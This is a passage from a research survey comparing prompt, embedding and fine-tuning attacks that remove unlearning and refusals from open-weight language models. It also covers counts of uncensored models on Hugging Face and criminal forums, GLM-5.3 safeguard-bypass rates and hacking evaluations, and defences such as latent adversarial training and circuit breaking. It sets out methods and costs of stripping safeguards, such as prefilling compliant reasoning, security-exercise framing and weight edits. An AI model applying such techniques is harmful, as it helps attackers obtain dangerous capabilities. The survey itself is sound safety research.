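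The distinction between criminals and states may also be weakening. In a threat intelligence report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. If that is right, criminals may soon be able to attempt intrusions that RAND's experts in 2024 expected only from states. AI helps much less with the other abilities that put states in the top classes, such as planting an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery or getting into a guarded building. A laboratory that meets SL3 should therefore expect more capable hackers than the level was designed for, though most criminals will probably still lack a state's spies.

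## The attacks compared on the same models

Someone who has a model's weights, whether downloaded or stolen, can choose among all the attacks described so far. Success rates from separate papers are a poor guide to that choice, but two studies each ran many attacks on one set of models. Che and colleagues compared prompts with tampering attacks on models that had unlearned hazardous biology. *TamperBench* compares tampering attacks with one another on a wider range of models, and scores how well each model answers harmful requests.

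### Eleven attacks on a model trained to forget

Che's group applied eight unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 and saved a copy at eight points during each one, which gave them 64 models. They added one more that the developers of one method had already published.

Five of their attacks were prompts. GCG and its predecessor AutoPrompt use gradients, a third attack picks tokens using the model's own probabilities, a fourth has a language model write and revise the added text, and the fifth is a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. Of the six tampering attacks, one changed the embeddings, one changed the activations in an inner layer, one deleted some of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model. Those three were LoRA on Wikipedia text, LoRA on biology papers, and full fine-tuning on biology papers.

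Every attack had to be universal, meaning that a single piece of added text, set of vectors or altered model had to work for the whole test. Chen and colleagues had objected that in embedding attacks the attacker can put the answer into the vectors. The universality requirement largely resolves this objection, because one set of vectors can hardly contain the answers to every question in a long test.

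Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, was the best unlearning method. The table gives the share of WMDP-Bio questions the models answered correctly.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 after representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

Each question has four options, so a score of 0.26 is about what a model would get by guessing. Unlearning had lowered the score by 0.44. The best prompt attack won back 0.02 of that, or 5%:

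(0.28 − 0.26) / (0.70 − 0.26) = 0.05.

The best tampering attack won back 91%:

(0.66 − 0.26) / (0.70 − 0.26) = 0.91.

Even the 5% may not be recovered knowledge. The best prompt attack also raised the score of the original model, which had no knowledge removed, from 0.70 to 0.75. A well-chosen prompt can apparently make a model slightly better at taking the test.

Anyone who tested the rerouted model only with prompts would have had good reason to think the unlearning had worked. The model was still about as capable as before in other subjects. Che and colleagues averaged three tests of general ability, with half the weight on long written answers, and the average fell only from 0.65 to 0.64. They combined the two results into an unlearning score, which subtracts the loss of general ability from the loss of hazardous knowledge and divides by the most knowledge a model could lose:

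[(0.70 − 0.26) − (0.65 − 0.64)] / (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.96.

A perfect method would score 1, and the original model scores 0.

Most of the other seven methods were also vulnerable to tampering. Their scores were between 0.27 and 0.39 under the best prompt attack, and the best tampering attack raised six of them to between 0.57 and 0.71. The seventh reached only 0.36, but that model was one of the two that could barely write fluent text.

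### Recovery in 16 steps or fewer

Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering. Che's group report that 16 or fewer training steps were enough to undo the unlearning, though the paper's appendix also lists a few runs of 25 and 50 steps. Every unlearning method that had preserved general ability lost more than 30 percentage points of its effect.

The exact limit matters little, because a single step of full fine-tuning on harmless biology papers raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Those papers don't contain the hazardous facts, and one step is far too little training to teach a model a subject. So the knowledge was almost certainly still in the weights, and the unlearning had only made it hard to reach.

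For each of the 65 models, the group then compared the better result from LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers with the best result from the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the models.

The researchers repeated the comparison using prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the co-authors connected with the institute knew how these attacks worked. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models, so the private attacks were somewhat harder to match than those in the earlier comparison.

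These counts make the evidence look broader than it is. The 65 models all descend from one version of Llama 3, and most are copies saved at different points in the same eight training runs. If fine-tuning beats prompts on one copy, it will probably beat them on the next, so the result is closer to eight or nine independent tests than to 65.

Fine-tuning also needed the least computing. The gradient-guided prompt searches took between 2,560 and 25,600 forward passes. The embedding and latent-space attacks each took 600 forward passes and 600 backward passes, which calculate the gradients. Fine-tuning took at most 16 of each. These counts are only a rough guide to the computing needed, because a training pass handles several texts at once and the texts vary in length, but the differences are large.

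Prompt attacks did better in a smaller experiment on refusals, in which Che and colleagues tested nine existing versions of Llama 3. Fine-tuning still beat the five standard prompt attacks on the eight models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. It did not beat them on the ninth, because someone had already removed that model's refusals, which left little for any attack to add.

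But fine-tuning generally did not beat Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. All the other attacks used a single turn. A model with refusal training still has its knowledge in usable form, so a skilled questioner may be able to get it to answer. That seems much harder when unlearning has disrupted the knowledge.

### Nine attacks on 21 models

*TamperBench* covers more models and searches more thoroughly for the best version of each fine-tuning attack, but its main comparison leaves out prompt attacks. Its 21 models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Five are versions of Llama 3 with added defences.

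One of the nine attacks optimises embeddings. The other eight are forms of fine-tuning: LoRA and full fine-tuning on harmful examples, the same two methods on harmless text, full fine-tuning on harmful examples in French, and three kinds of jailbreak-tuning.

For each fine-tuning attack on each model, the researchers used software to try 40 combinations of training settings. They discarded any combination that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its starting value, so a model that began at 0.45 had to stay above about 0.40. They then reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the remaining combinations.

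When the researchers removed the limit, the fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B that scored highest on harm scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

The table gives the mean scores across the 21 models for the attacks that used harmful examples.

| Attack | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning that sets helpfulness against caution | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA | 0.81 |
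| Jailbreak-tuning with a trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Full fine-tuning in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning based on style | 0.76 |

A model could score 0.84 by giving perfect answers to 84% of the requests and refusing the rest, or by answering all of them with an average rating of about 4.4 out of 5, so the score isn't the percentage of requests it answered.

The first kind of jailbreak-tuning in the table scored highest on 14 of the 21 models. But its lead over ordinary fine-tuning is small, and each score is the best of 40 trials, so chance may affect the order. An attacker would notice little difference between 0.84 and 0.81. LoRA is also simpler to use afterwards, because the user doesn't have to add anything to the request.

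All 21 models, including the five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Fine-tuning on harmless text did less damage. On the undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, the average score was 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless text and 0.85 under the malicious attacks.

*TamperBench* describes the embedding attack's effect as "comparatively mild" on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the same models were highly vulnerable to fine-tuning. Before any defence, their average scores under malicious attacks ranged from 0.82 to 0.85, and each model's worst result was between 0.86 and 0.90.

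The researchers also found no sign that larger models resist fine-tuning better. After LoRA, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its smaller version. After jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88, almost the same as the smaller model's 0.89. The LoRA runs on the larger models used far fewer training examples than the main experiment, so more data might have raised their scores. These checks covered two larger models and two kinds of fine-tuning, but not how model size affects embedding attacks.

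### Why an earlier study favoured embeddings

In 2024 Schwinn and colleagues concluded the opposite, that embedding attacks take less compute than fine-tuning and succeed at least as often. The table shows how the three comparisons differ.

| | Schwinn and colleagues | Che and colleagues | *TamperBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | 65 unlearned versions of Llama 3 | 21 models from three families |
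| Measure | Share of requests answered | Correct answers to biology questions | Graded quality of harmful answers |
| Embedding attack | Universal, with no limit on the vectors | Universal, with limited changes | One setting from earlier work |
| Fine-tuning attack | One short run | Several runs | 40 trials for each attack and model |
| More effective attack | Embeddings | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |

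The choice of model probably explains little of the disagreement. Schwinn's group also got very high success rates with universal vectors on a Mistral model, so their attack isn't limited to Llama 2.

The scoring method probably matters more. A success rate can count a vague or wrong answer as a full success, while StrongREJECT penalizes vague answers and WMDP-Bio penalizes wrong ones. An embedding attack is designed only to make the model begin by agreeing, which can be enough to raise a success rate. Fine-tuning on whole answers also trains the model to produce the rest of the answer. An attack that is good at getting agreement could therefore do well in 2024 and less well on the later tests.

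In their one result that didn't depend on refusal phrases, Schwinn and colleagues rated the answers with a toxicity classifier, and the embedding attack raised the ratings more than fine-tuning did. But the classifier mostly recognises explicit language, and the researchers found that it often missed subtler harm. It could give a low rating to dangerous instructions that are polite and accurate, so an attacker can learn little from this result about which method gives better help.

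The researchers also tuned the two attacks unequally, and each group favoured a different one. Schwinn's group tried five ways of optimising their vectors and kept the most stable, but compared the result with a single fine-tuning run. *TamperBench* searched 40 settings for every fine-tuning attack and none for the embedding attack, because each embedding run took a lot of compute. In both cases, the attack that got more tuning performed better.

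Che's group didn't run a 40-trial search, and fine-tuning was still the stronger attack. But they put the embedding attack at a different disadvantage by limiting how far the vectors could move and changing only a fixed introduction that came before every question. The attack that Schwinn's group proposed has no such limit. None of the three studies tests both attacks without restrictions and with equal tuning, so the size of fine-tuning's advantage is still uncertain.

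Requiring the attack to be universal also favors fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model already meets this requirement because the same altered weights process every request, whereas universal embedding vectors can't be fitted to each one. The requirement is fair for an attacker who wants to use the model every day, but less fair for someone with one question.

The compute an attack needs also depends on the number of questions. In *TamperBench*, one embedding run used seven to eight times as much compute as one fine-tuning attack, apparently the reverse of the 2024 finding. This is likely because the embedding attack optimised new vectors for each test request, while a single fine-tuned model answered them all. If the run covered all 313 StrongREJECT requests, one fine-tuning attack used about as much compute as finding vectors for 40 of them. The embedding attack would then use less compute for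 a handful of questions, and fine-tuning would use less for hundreds.

That calculation leaves out the search for good settings. The higher fine-tuning scores in *TamperBench* came from forty trials, which together took about five times as much computing as the single embedding run. An attacker can avoid most of this computing by copying settings that already work. A few fixed settings were enough in the experiments by Che and colleagues.

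The 2024 claim therefore still holds for someone who wants a few answers quickly and doesn't mind checking their quality, but not as a general ranking. Fine-tuning had the stronger effect in both later studies, and a working fine-tuned model is cheap enough that few attackers would choose embedding attacks to save money.

### What small models and refusal scores leave untested

Even on the same benchmark, scores depend on the judge. *TamperBench* uses a language model as the judge for its main results, and also uses a smaller model trained to predict that judge's grades. Under malicious attacks, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model averaged 0.85 with the main judge and 0.76 with the smaller one. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and 0.62, respectively. The smaller judge still found large effects, but the exact scores are uncertain by more than the gap between the leading attacks.

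A high StrongREJECT score doesn't show that a model's answers are correct. The limit on lost ability helps, but it is measured only with MMLU-Pro. When tampering lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 10% or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of skills used in biology research, did not follow this pattern. A tampered model could therefore stay within the limit but lose much of the laboratory knowledge that would make it dangerous.

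Another difficulty is that small models sometimes fail to produce a sensible answer. The researchers read ten answers from each of several models before and after LoRA. Before LoRA, the Qwen3-4B chat model refused five requests and wrote incoherent text for the other five. After LoRA, it answered seven, refused two and wrote incoherent text for one. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model went from three refusals to none. LoRA made both models more willing to answer, but models of this size may still know too little to help with anything difficult.

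WMDP-Bio comes closer to measuring dangerous knowledge, but neither study tested whether a tampered model could carry out a long task, such as breaking into a network with software tools. The largest model in either study has 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest open-weight models now available. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss is better evidence on long tasks, though it didn't compare fine-tuning with embedding attacks.

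Both sets of results also omit refusal-direction removal. This gap matters because the edit takes little compute and preserved answer quality better than fine-tuning did in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, so it might have ranked well in a test that penalises lost ability. The two studies therefore support the claim that changing the weights works better than changing the embeddings, but they don't show which way of changing the weights works best.

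### Using tampering to predict prompt attacks

Tampering attacks may also be useful to the developer of a closed model, who has the weights even though customers don't. The developer can test many prompts before release but can't foresee those that attackers will invent later, so the model could give worse answers than any found in testing.

Fine-tuning can give a more cautious estimate of what prompts could do. If a few training steps bring back hazardous knowledge, the model still contains it, and some future prompt could reach it. The results on 64 and 60 of the 65 models suggest that a developer who assumes prompts could do as much damage as fine-tuning will seldom underestimate the risk. The exceptions and the success of Cascade show that this is not guaranteed.

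A developer may also want to know which of two models is more vulnerable to prompts. Fine-tuning is less useful for this, probably because it restores most of the knowledge in nearly every model. Weaker attacks leave more variation between models. Che and colleagues found that when embedding or latent-space attacks recovered more knowledge from a model, prompts tended to recover more too. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text predicted vulnerability to prompts about as well.

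The attacks seem to exploit some of the same weaknesses. In a principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns in a large table of results, three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation across the 11 attacks and 65 models. The most important one separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks.

They then tested whether tampering results help predict how well the strongest prompt attack works on a language model. They trained a simple statistical model to make this prediction from the success of other attacks. To make the test realistic, they held out all the models from one unlearning method at a time. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 with four prompt attacks as inputs, and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. Squaring these correlations shows that the share of the variation explained rose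 from approximately 59% to 69%.

This improvement is useful, but it applies only to the strongest prompt attack. Tampering results did not consistently help predict how well prompt attacks work on average. Results from different prompt attacks correlate at 0.78 to 0.97, so a developer can estimate the average by running a few of them.

GCG and AutoPrompt, the two most effective prompt attacks, had a correlation of 0.88 with each other. This makes the test less realistic, because a new attack may have little in common with the old ones. Known prompts would then be a poorer guide to the new attack, so Che and colleagues argue that the experiment understates the value of tampering. That is plausible, but tampering might be a poorer guide too.

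All the correlations were weaker with the institute's private attacks than with the standard prompts. They remained clearest for deleting weights and for fine-tuning on harmless text, and were less clear for the embedding and latent-space attacks.

Success in tampering with a model on WMDP-Bio also did little to predict the model's results on the institute's own evaluation of hazardous biology, once the researchers had allowed for the correlation of 0.64 between models' scores on the two tests. Harmless fine-tuning and deleting weights were again partial exceptions.

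The evidence is even weaker for refusals. Across the nine models in that experiment, Che's group found no reliable correlation between tampering and the five standard prompt attacks. They did find one between tampering and Cascade, but nine related models are too few to confirm or rule out a correlation in either case. A developer who wants to use embedding attacks as an early warning would first need to check, on their own models, that the results correlate with those of the prompts people use.

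## What attackers are seen to do

Laboratory tests measure what attackers could do, but evidence of what people actually do comes mostly from the altered models they share and the software they build on those models. Security agencies and AI companies also report misuse they discover. The evidence is most complete for changes to the weights, because altered models are files that people can upload, which lets others count them.

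### The people who remove refusals

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) has the most detailed count of uncensored models, whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. The company searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, for uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and also checked everything 15 prolific producers had published. A language model then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected about 30% as false positives.

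| Kind of upload | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Merges of uncensored models with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

The compressed copies store the weights less precisely so that a model fits on an ordinary computer. Making one takes no knowledge of how refusals work, and the copies and originals mostly come from different people. At least 1,055 accounts published originals and at least 1,011 published copies, but only 24% of the producers did both. Most producers (61%) published a single model. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. The largest takes requests from the public. Another runs a conversion service that has processed more than 26,000 models of all kinds, of which uncensored models are a small part.

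Until November 2025, people had to understand a model's internal workings to edit out its refusals. A free tool then reduced the job to one command. Producers published about 89 original edited models a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The tool probably explains only part of the growth. It accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. If that share is typical of the whole period after its release, people using other methods were publishing about 155 originals a month, well above the earlier 89. Another cause may be the larger choice of open models to alter. Models of Chinese origin went from 1% of new uploads in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes this to the availability of Alibaba's Qwen models rather than to a preference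 for Chinese ones.

These numbers are a poor measure of danger. About 41% of the uploaded models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found that removing refusals unlocks more capability in larger models, so one altered copy of a very capable model could matter more than a thousand altered small ones.

### The people who use the results

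10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. People were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the editing tool appeared. At about that time, a popular registry was letting people download and run a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention that registry, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models, which the registry offers by default, powers 30% of the applications.

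The timing is only a correlation, but it suggests that people who build things with uncensored models care more about convenience than about the number of models available. Some of their users need no technical skill, because in 110 cases the code connects the model to the messaging service Telegram, where they can talk to it without installing anything. One company commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known producer and sells access to it alongside mainstream models, for $0.20 per million input tokens.

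10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. It used the label for software designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, and for content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 75% ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. By function, 37% of all the applications are general chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools and 16% process documents. Defenders also use cybersecurity tools, and a model that refuses to discuss malware makes it harder for malware analysts to do their jobs.

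The 25% describes what the software is for and doesn't show that anyone has used it to commit a crime. Most of these projects also seem to have few users. Together they have about 11,600 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like, or about seven per project. The 109 applications that use one producer's models have 4,264 of those stars, and the rest average about five each. A criminal's private tool could be in use without having any stars, but it probably wouldn't be on GitHub.

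### Models that never refused

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar total by a different method. The researchers mapped 17,104 models on Hugging Face, linking each one to the models and datasets it came from. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored by other means, then trained a program to spread the labels through the map. The program could thus flag a model with an innocent name because its developer had trained it on data stripped of refusals. In total, the program identified 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers checked a random sample of 84 and all were uncensored, so the true error rate is unlikely to be above about 4%.

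But Lin's group call any model without proper safeguards "uncensored", whether or not someone removed them. The most downloaded model on their list, with more than 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model. It has had pre-training but no refusal training, so there were no safeguards to remove. The researchers point out that it has no moderation mechanisms. Companies and researchers download base models as a starting point for their own training, and automated systems may fetch the same file many times, so the 19 million downloads aren't evidence of 19 million people looking for harmful answers, or of any attack.

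The 11,598 models in Lin's study and the 12,360 uploads in the 10a Labs survey can't be compared to show a trend. 10a Labs tried to include only deliberately altered models, along with copies, merges and datasets. Lin's study included models that never had safeguards, and it mapped only a fraction of the roughly 700,000 language models on the site in June 2024.

Their wider definition is still useful for thinking about misuse, because someone who wants a harmful answer doesn't care whether a model lost its refusals or never had any. A base model is awkward to use because it continues text instead of following instructions, but people can train it to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. Anyone who uses the resulting model doesn't need GCG, an embedding attack or further fine-tuning.

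### What turns up on criminal forums

Lin and colleagues also searched seven directories of AI tools for commercial and criminal use, and found 52 web applications running on uncensored models. These offered erotic role-play and storytelling, unrestricted chat, help with hacking, and malicious code. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. People use uncensored models to generate sexual content involving children, so the large share of erotic uses doesn't make the harm trivial.

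The researchers found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. The main uses were again erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members were giving beginners detailed instructions for building their own cheap substitutes for the malicious chatbots that other criminals sell. These listings are better evidence of criminal intent than anything on GitHub, though 32 is very few compared with 11,598 models. They also show that people can spread these skills by teaching as well as by sharing files.

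Criminals had already been using uncensored models this way. Lin's group cite an earlier investigation of 212 malicious services, which identified eight language models behind them. Some of those services used uncensored models to write phishing emails, build phishing websites and produce code for exploiting security flaws. A small model may be good enough for ordinary cybercrime of this kind.

### GLM-5.3 and its refusals

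The uncensored models in these surveys are mostly small and date from March 2026 or earlier. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched on August 14, 2026, is much stronger. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and a licence that lets people do almost anything with it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and held back the weights for two weeks because it was so good at finding them.

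*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GLM-5.3 that the researchers ran for Anthropic. In simulated tests, they ran each variant 50 times and got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the method. Vonk's commentary on the report, *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), gives the result for each method.

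| Method | What it requires | How often GLM-5.3 complied |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that the attack is a security exercise | Text access | 64% |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning, as if it had already agreed | Control of the software, or a service that allows it | 92% |
| Editing the weights to remove refusals | The weights | 100% |

None of these methods uses gradients to search for an input. The method in the middle row makes much of that search unnecessary, because someone who runs the model on their own computer can write the compliant opening that GCG and the embedding attack try to produce, and let the model continue. The gap between 92% and 100% is four answers out of 50 and may be chance, so even editing the weights didn't clearly improve on typing a few sentences.

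But the edit has a lasting effect. Before the edit, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests when the researchers simply asked. Afterwards it refused between 2% and 12%, and its score on science questions did not fall. The work took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it in about 600 hours for $1,200.

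That is far more than the $2.50 *Badllama 3* reports for fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model. GLM-5.3 is less than five times as large, so size alone can't explain the difference. The lower estimate for an experienced team suggests that much of the time went into learning what worked. Few people will have to pay this, though, because altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

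Running the model is a bigger obstacle for most people. At four bits per weight, 320 billion parameters take up about 160 GB, which is too much for a home graphics card. An attacker has to rent data-centre hardware or find someone who hosts an altered copy.

The report also states that these attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. That comparison is less informative than it sounds, because Anthropic doesn't let customers write the start of Claude's reasoning or access its weights. Only the story about a security exercise was tested on both companies' models under the same conditions. Claude refused and GLM-5.3 usually didn't, so GLM-5.3's refusal training seems to be weaker. The 100% result is weaker evidence about Z.ai in particular, because researchers have also removed most refusals from open models by Meta and OpenAI.

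### What GLM-5.3 can do once it complies

Anthropic also measured GLM-5.3's hacking ability, using isolated systems and targets that existed only for the tests. In ExploitBench, a model must turn a known bug in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. On 100 tasks to take full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic interprets this as crossing a threshold. Four successes in 100 is limited evidence for that, but the browser results also support it.

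In a less formal trial, a researcher left GLM-5.3 to examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour overseeing it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome bug into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human help. Using the model for this would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

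Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, because it sells access to models whose weights it doesn't publish, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk, who usually argues for running models locally, raises this point and adds that the report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. OpenAI has a similar interest. Three days after the launch, its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with strong hacking skills. Z.ai isn't neutral either, since a warning that its model is dangerously capable also advertises the model.

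Several organisations that don't sell a rival model have reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's cyberattack ability. In September, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by the security research firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's.

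CAISI also found that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models. It scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, against 100% for the leading American model, and 9.4% against 44.4% on a related test, ExploitGym. These percentages differ greatly from Anthropic's because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits and included every attempt.

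Despite their different headlines, the Anthropic and CAISI assessments are both consistent with GLM-5.3, an open model, having roughly caught up with the closed models of the spring. Anthropic found it nearly equal to a model Anthropic had announced in April, four months before GLM-5.3's launch. CAISI put it about four months behind the best American models.

Other estimates of the delay are similar or somewhat longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI and finds that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a delay of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model. The delay had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment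 of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before GLM-5.2.

The delay may matter less to criminals than it appears from these numbers. Anthropic and CAISI both tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, and criminals can't normally get them in that form. The best closed model a criminal can get blocks many hacking requests, so a less advanced model that blocks nothing could be more useful.

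One use that seems realistic is exploiting flaws that others have already found and fixed. Open-source projects often publish the code that fixes a flaw before their users receive the update, and anyone who reads the fix can work out what the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The victim would only have to click once. This was a researcher's test, but criminals already use published flaws in a similar way, and many of them could afford the price.

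### Whether the harm has appeared

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Anthropic on October 6. He argued that no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its weights came out, and that this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

The challenge is reasonable, because people have often predicted disaster from open models. But Lambert was writing less than six weeks after Z.ai released the weights at the end of August. A criminal needs time to set up the model and attack someone, the victim needs time to notice, and investigators may take months to publish what they found.

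Attribution is also harder than Lambert's argument requires. Investigators can examine the malware or the phishing page, but a finished program doesn't normally show which model helped write it. If the attacker ran the model privately, no company has a record of the requests. GLM-5.3 could therefore cause serious harm without anyone tracing it to the model.

A large increase in attacks would be visible even if no one could tell which model was used, and there is some sign of one. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that on November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

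The rise began shortly after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but the timing is weak evidence that the release caused it. Other models also became available in 2026, and resold access does not depend on open weights. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and it thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. By late November there was evidence that open models were helping attackers, but the attacks were not the wave of newly discovered browser exploits that Anthropic's tests had made plausible. Lambert's argument was weaker by then for attacks in general, but it still held fairly well for the most serious kind.

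The kinds of access the agency describes affect which attacks people need. Someone who buys resold access to a closed model has got around the provider's limits on who can have an account, but hasn't changed the model. They still have to get past its refusals and filters, perhaps by lying about what they are doing. Someone who uses a cheap open model may have downloaded an altered version, lied to the original, or asked for things it would do anyway. Many steps in an intrusion, such as writing a script to sort through files, look harmless on their own.

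Price is one reason attackers use open models. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, June 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled leading American models in ability and cost roughly half as much to run. An attacker who tries thousands of targets may choose a model on price alone, so the use of an open model in a crime does not prove that someone first removed its safeguards.

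### What public counts miss

Public counts of altered models are too high in some ways and too low in others. 10a Labs counts uploads rather than separate sets of weights, so an altered model that is also uploaded in five compressed formats counts as six. Download figures count files rather than people. Keyword searches mainly find models advertised as uncensored, and the counts miss altered models that are never released. The most capable criminals and states have good reason to keep theirs private.

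Copies also spread beyond the site where researchers look for them. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other platforms. Since 10a Labs collected its data, the models of one of the three largest copiers, which made up 11% of all the copies, have disappeared from Hugging Face. A new count would be lower, but anyone who had already downloaded those models would still have them.

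Threat reports have a different bias. The best-documented cases of AI-assisted crime involve closed models, because AI companies can study what their own customers do. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects privately run agents to help criminals with many steps of an intrusion, including breaking in, staying undetected and moving through a network. Saxe's examples of people already using agents this way come from Anthropic's reports on the misuse of Claude, which Anthropic could observe. If the same attackers moved to a model on their own hardware, there might be fewer published cases but just as many attacks.

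The surveys of uncensored models are particularly uninformative about embedding attacks and prompt searches such as GCG. 10a Labs looked for models altered by refusal-direction removal, fine-tuning or merging, all of which produce a new file. Embedding attacks and GCG normally leave the model file unchanged, so a criminal could use either without adding to the count. The large number of uncensored models is good evidence that people change weights, but it isn't evidence that they avoid the other attacks.

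Embedding attacks are probably still rare among criminals, because anyone able to run one can usually download an altered version of the model instead. That argument is weakest just after a release, before anyone has published an altered version, and for models so large or obscure that nobody makes one.

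## Whether open models can withstand changes to their weights

Since a developer can't recall a published model, its safeguards last only if they survive changes to the weights. Researchers have tried to build such safeguards by training a model against perturbed activations or simulated fine-tuning, and by keeping hazardous material out of its training data.

### Training against disturbed activations

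Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses the latent-space attack as a training exercise. One optimisation looks for a limited change, δ, to the inner activations that makes the model misbehave. Another adjusts the weights, W, so that the model behaves well in spite of it. Together they aim for

min over W of [max over δ of L(W, δ)],

where L is high when the model gives a harmful answer.

Circuit breaking doesn't need an attacker during training. The developer runs harmless and harmful text through both the original model and the new one. On harmless text, the new activations should match the old ones. On harmful text they should be at right angles to the old ones, which means that the cosine

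(h_new · h_old) / (|h_new| |h_old|)

should be 0 instead of 1. This scrambles what the original model encoded about the harmful text, so the later layers can't turn it into a useful answer.

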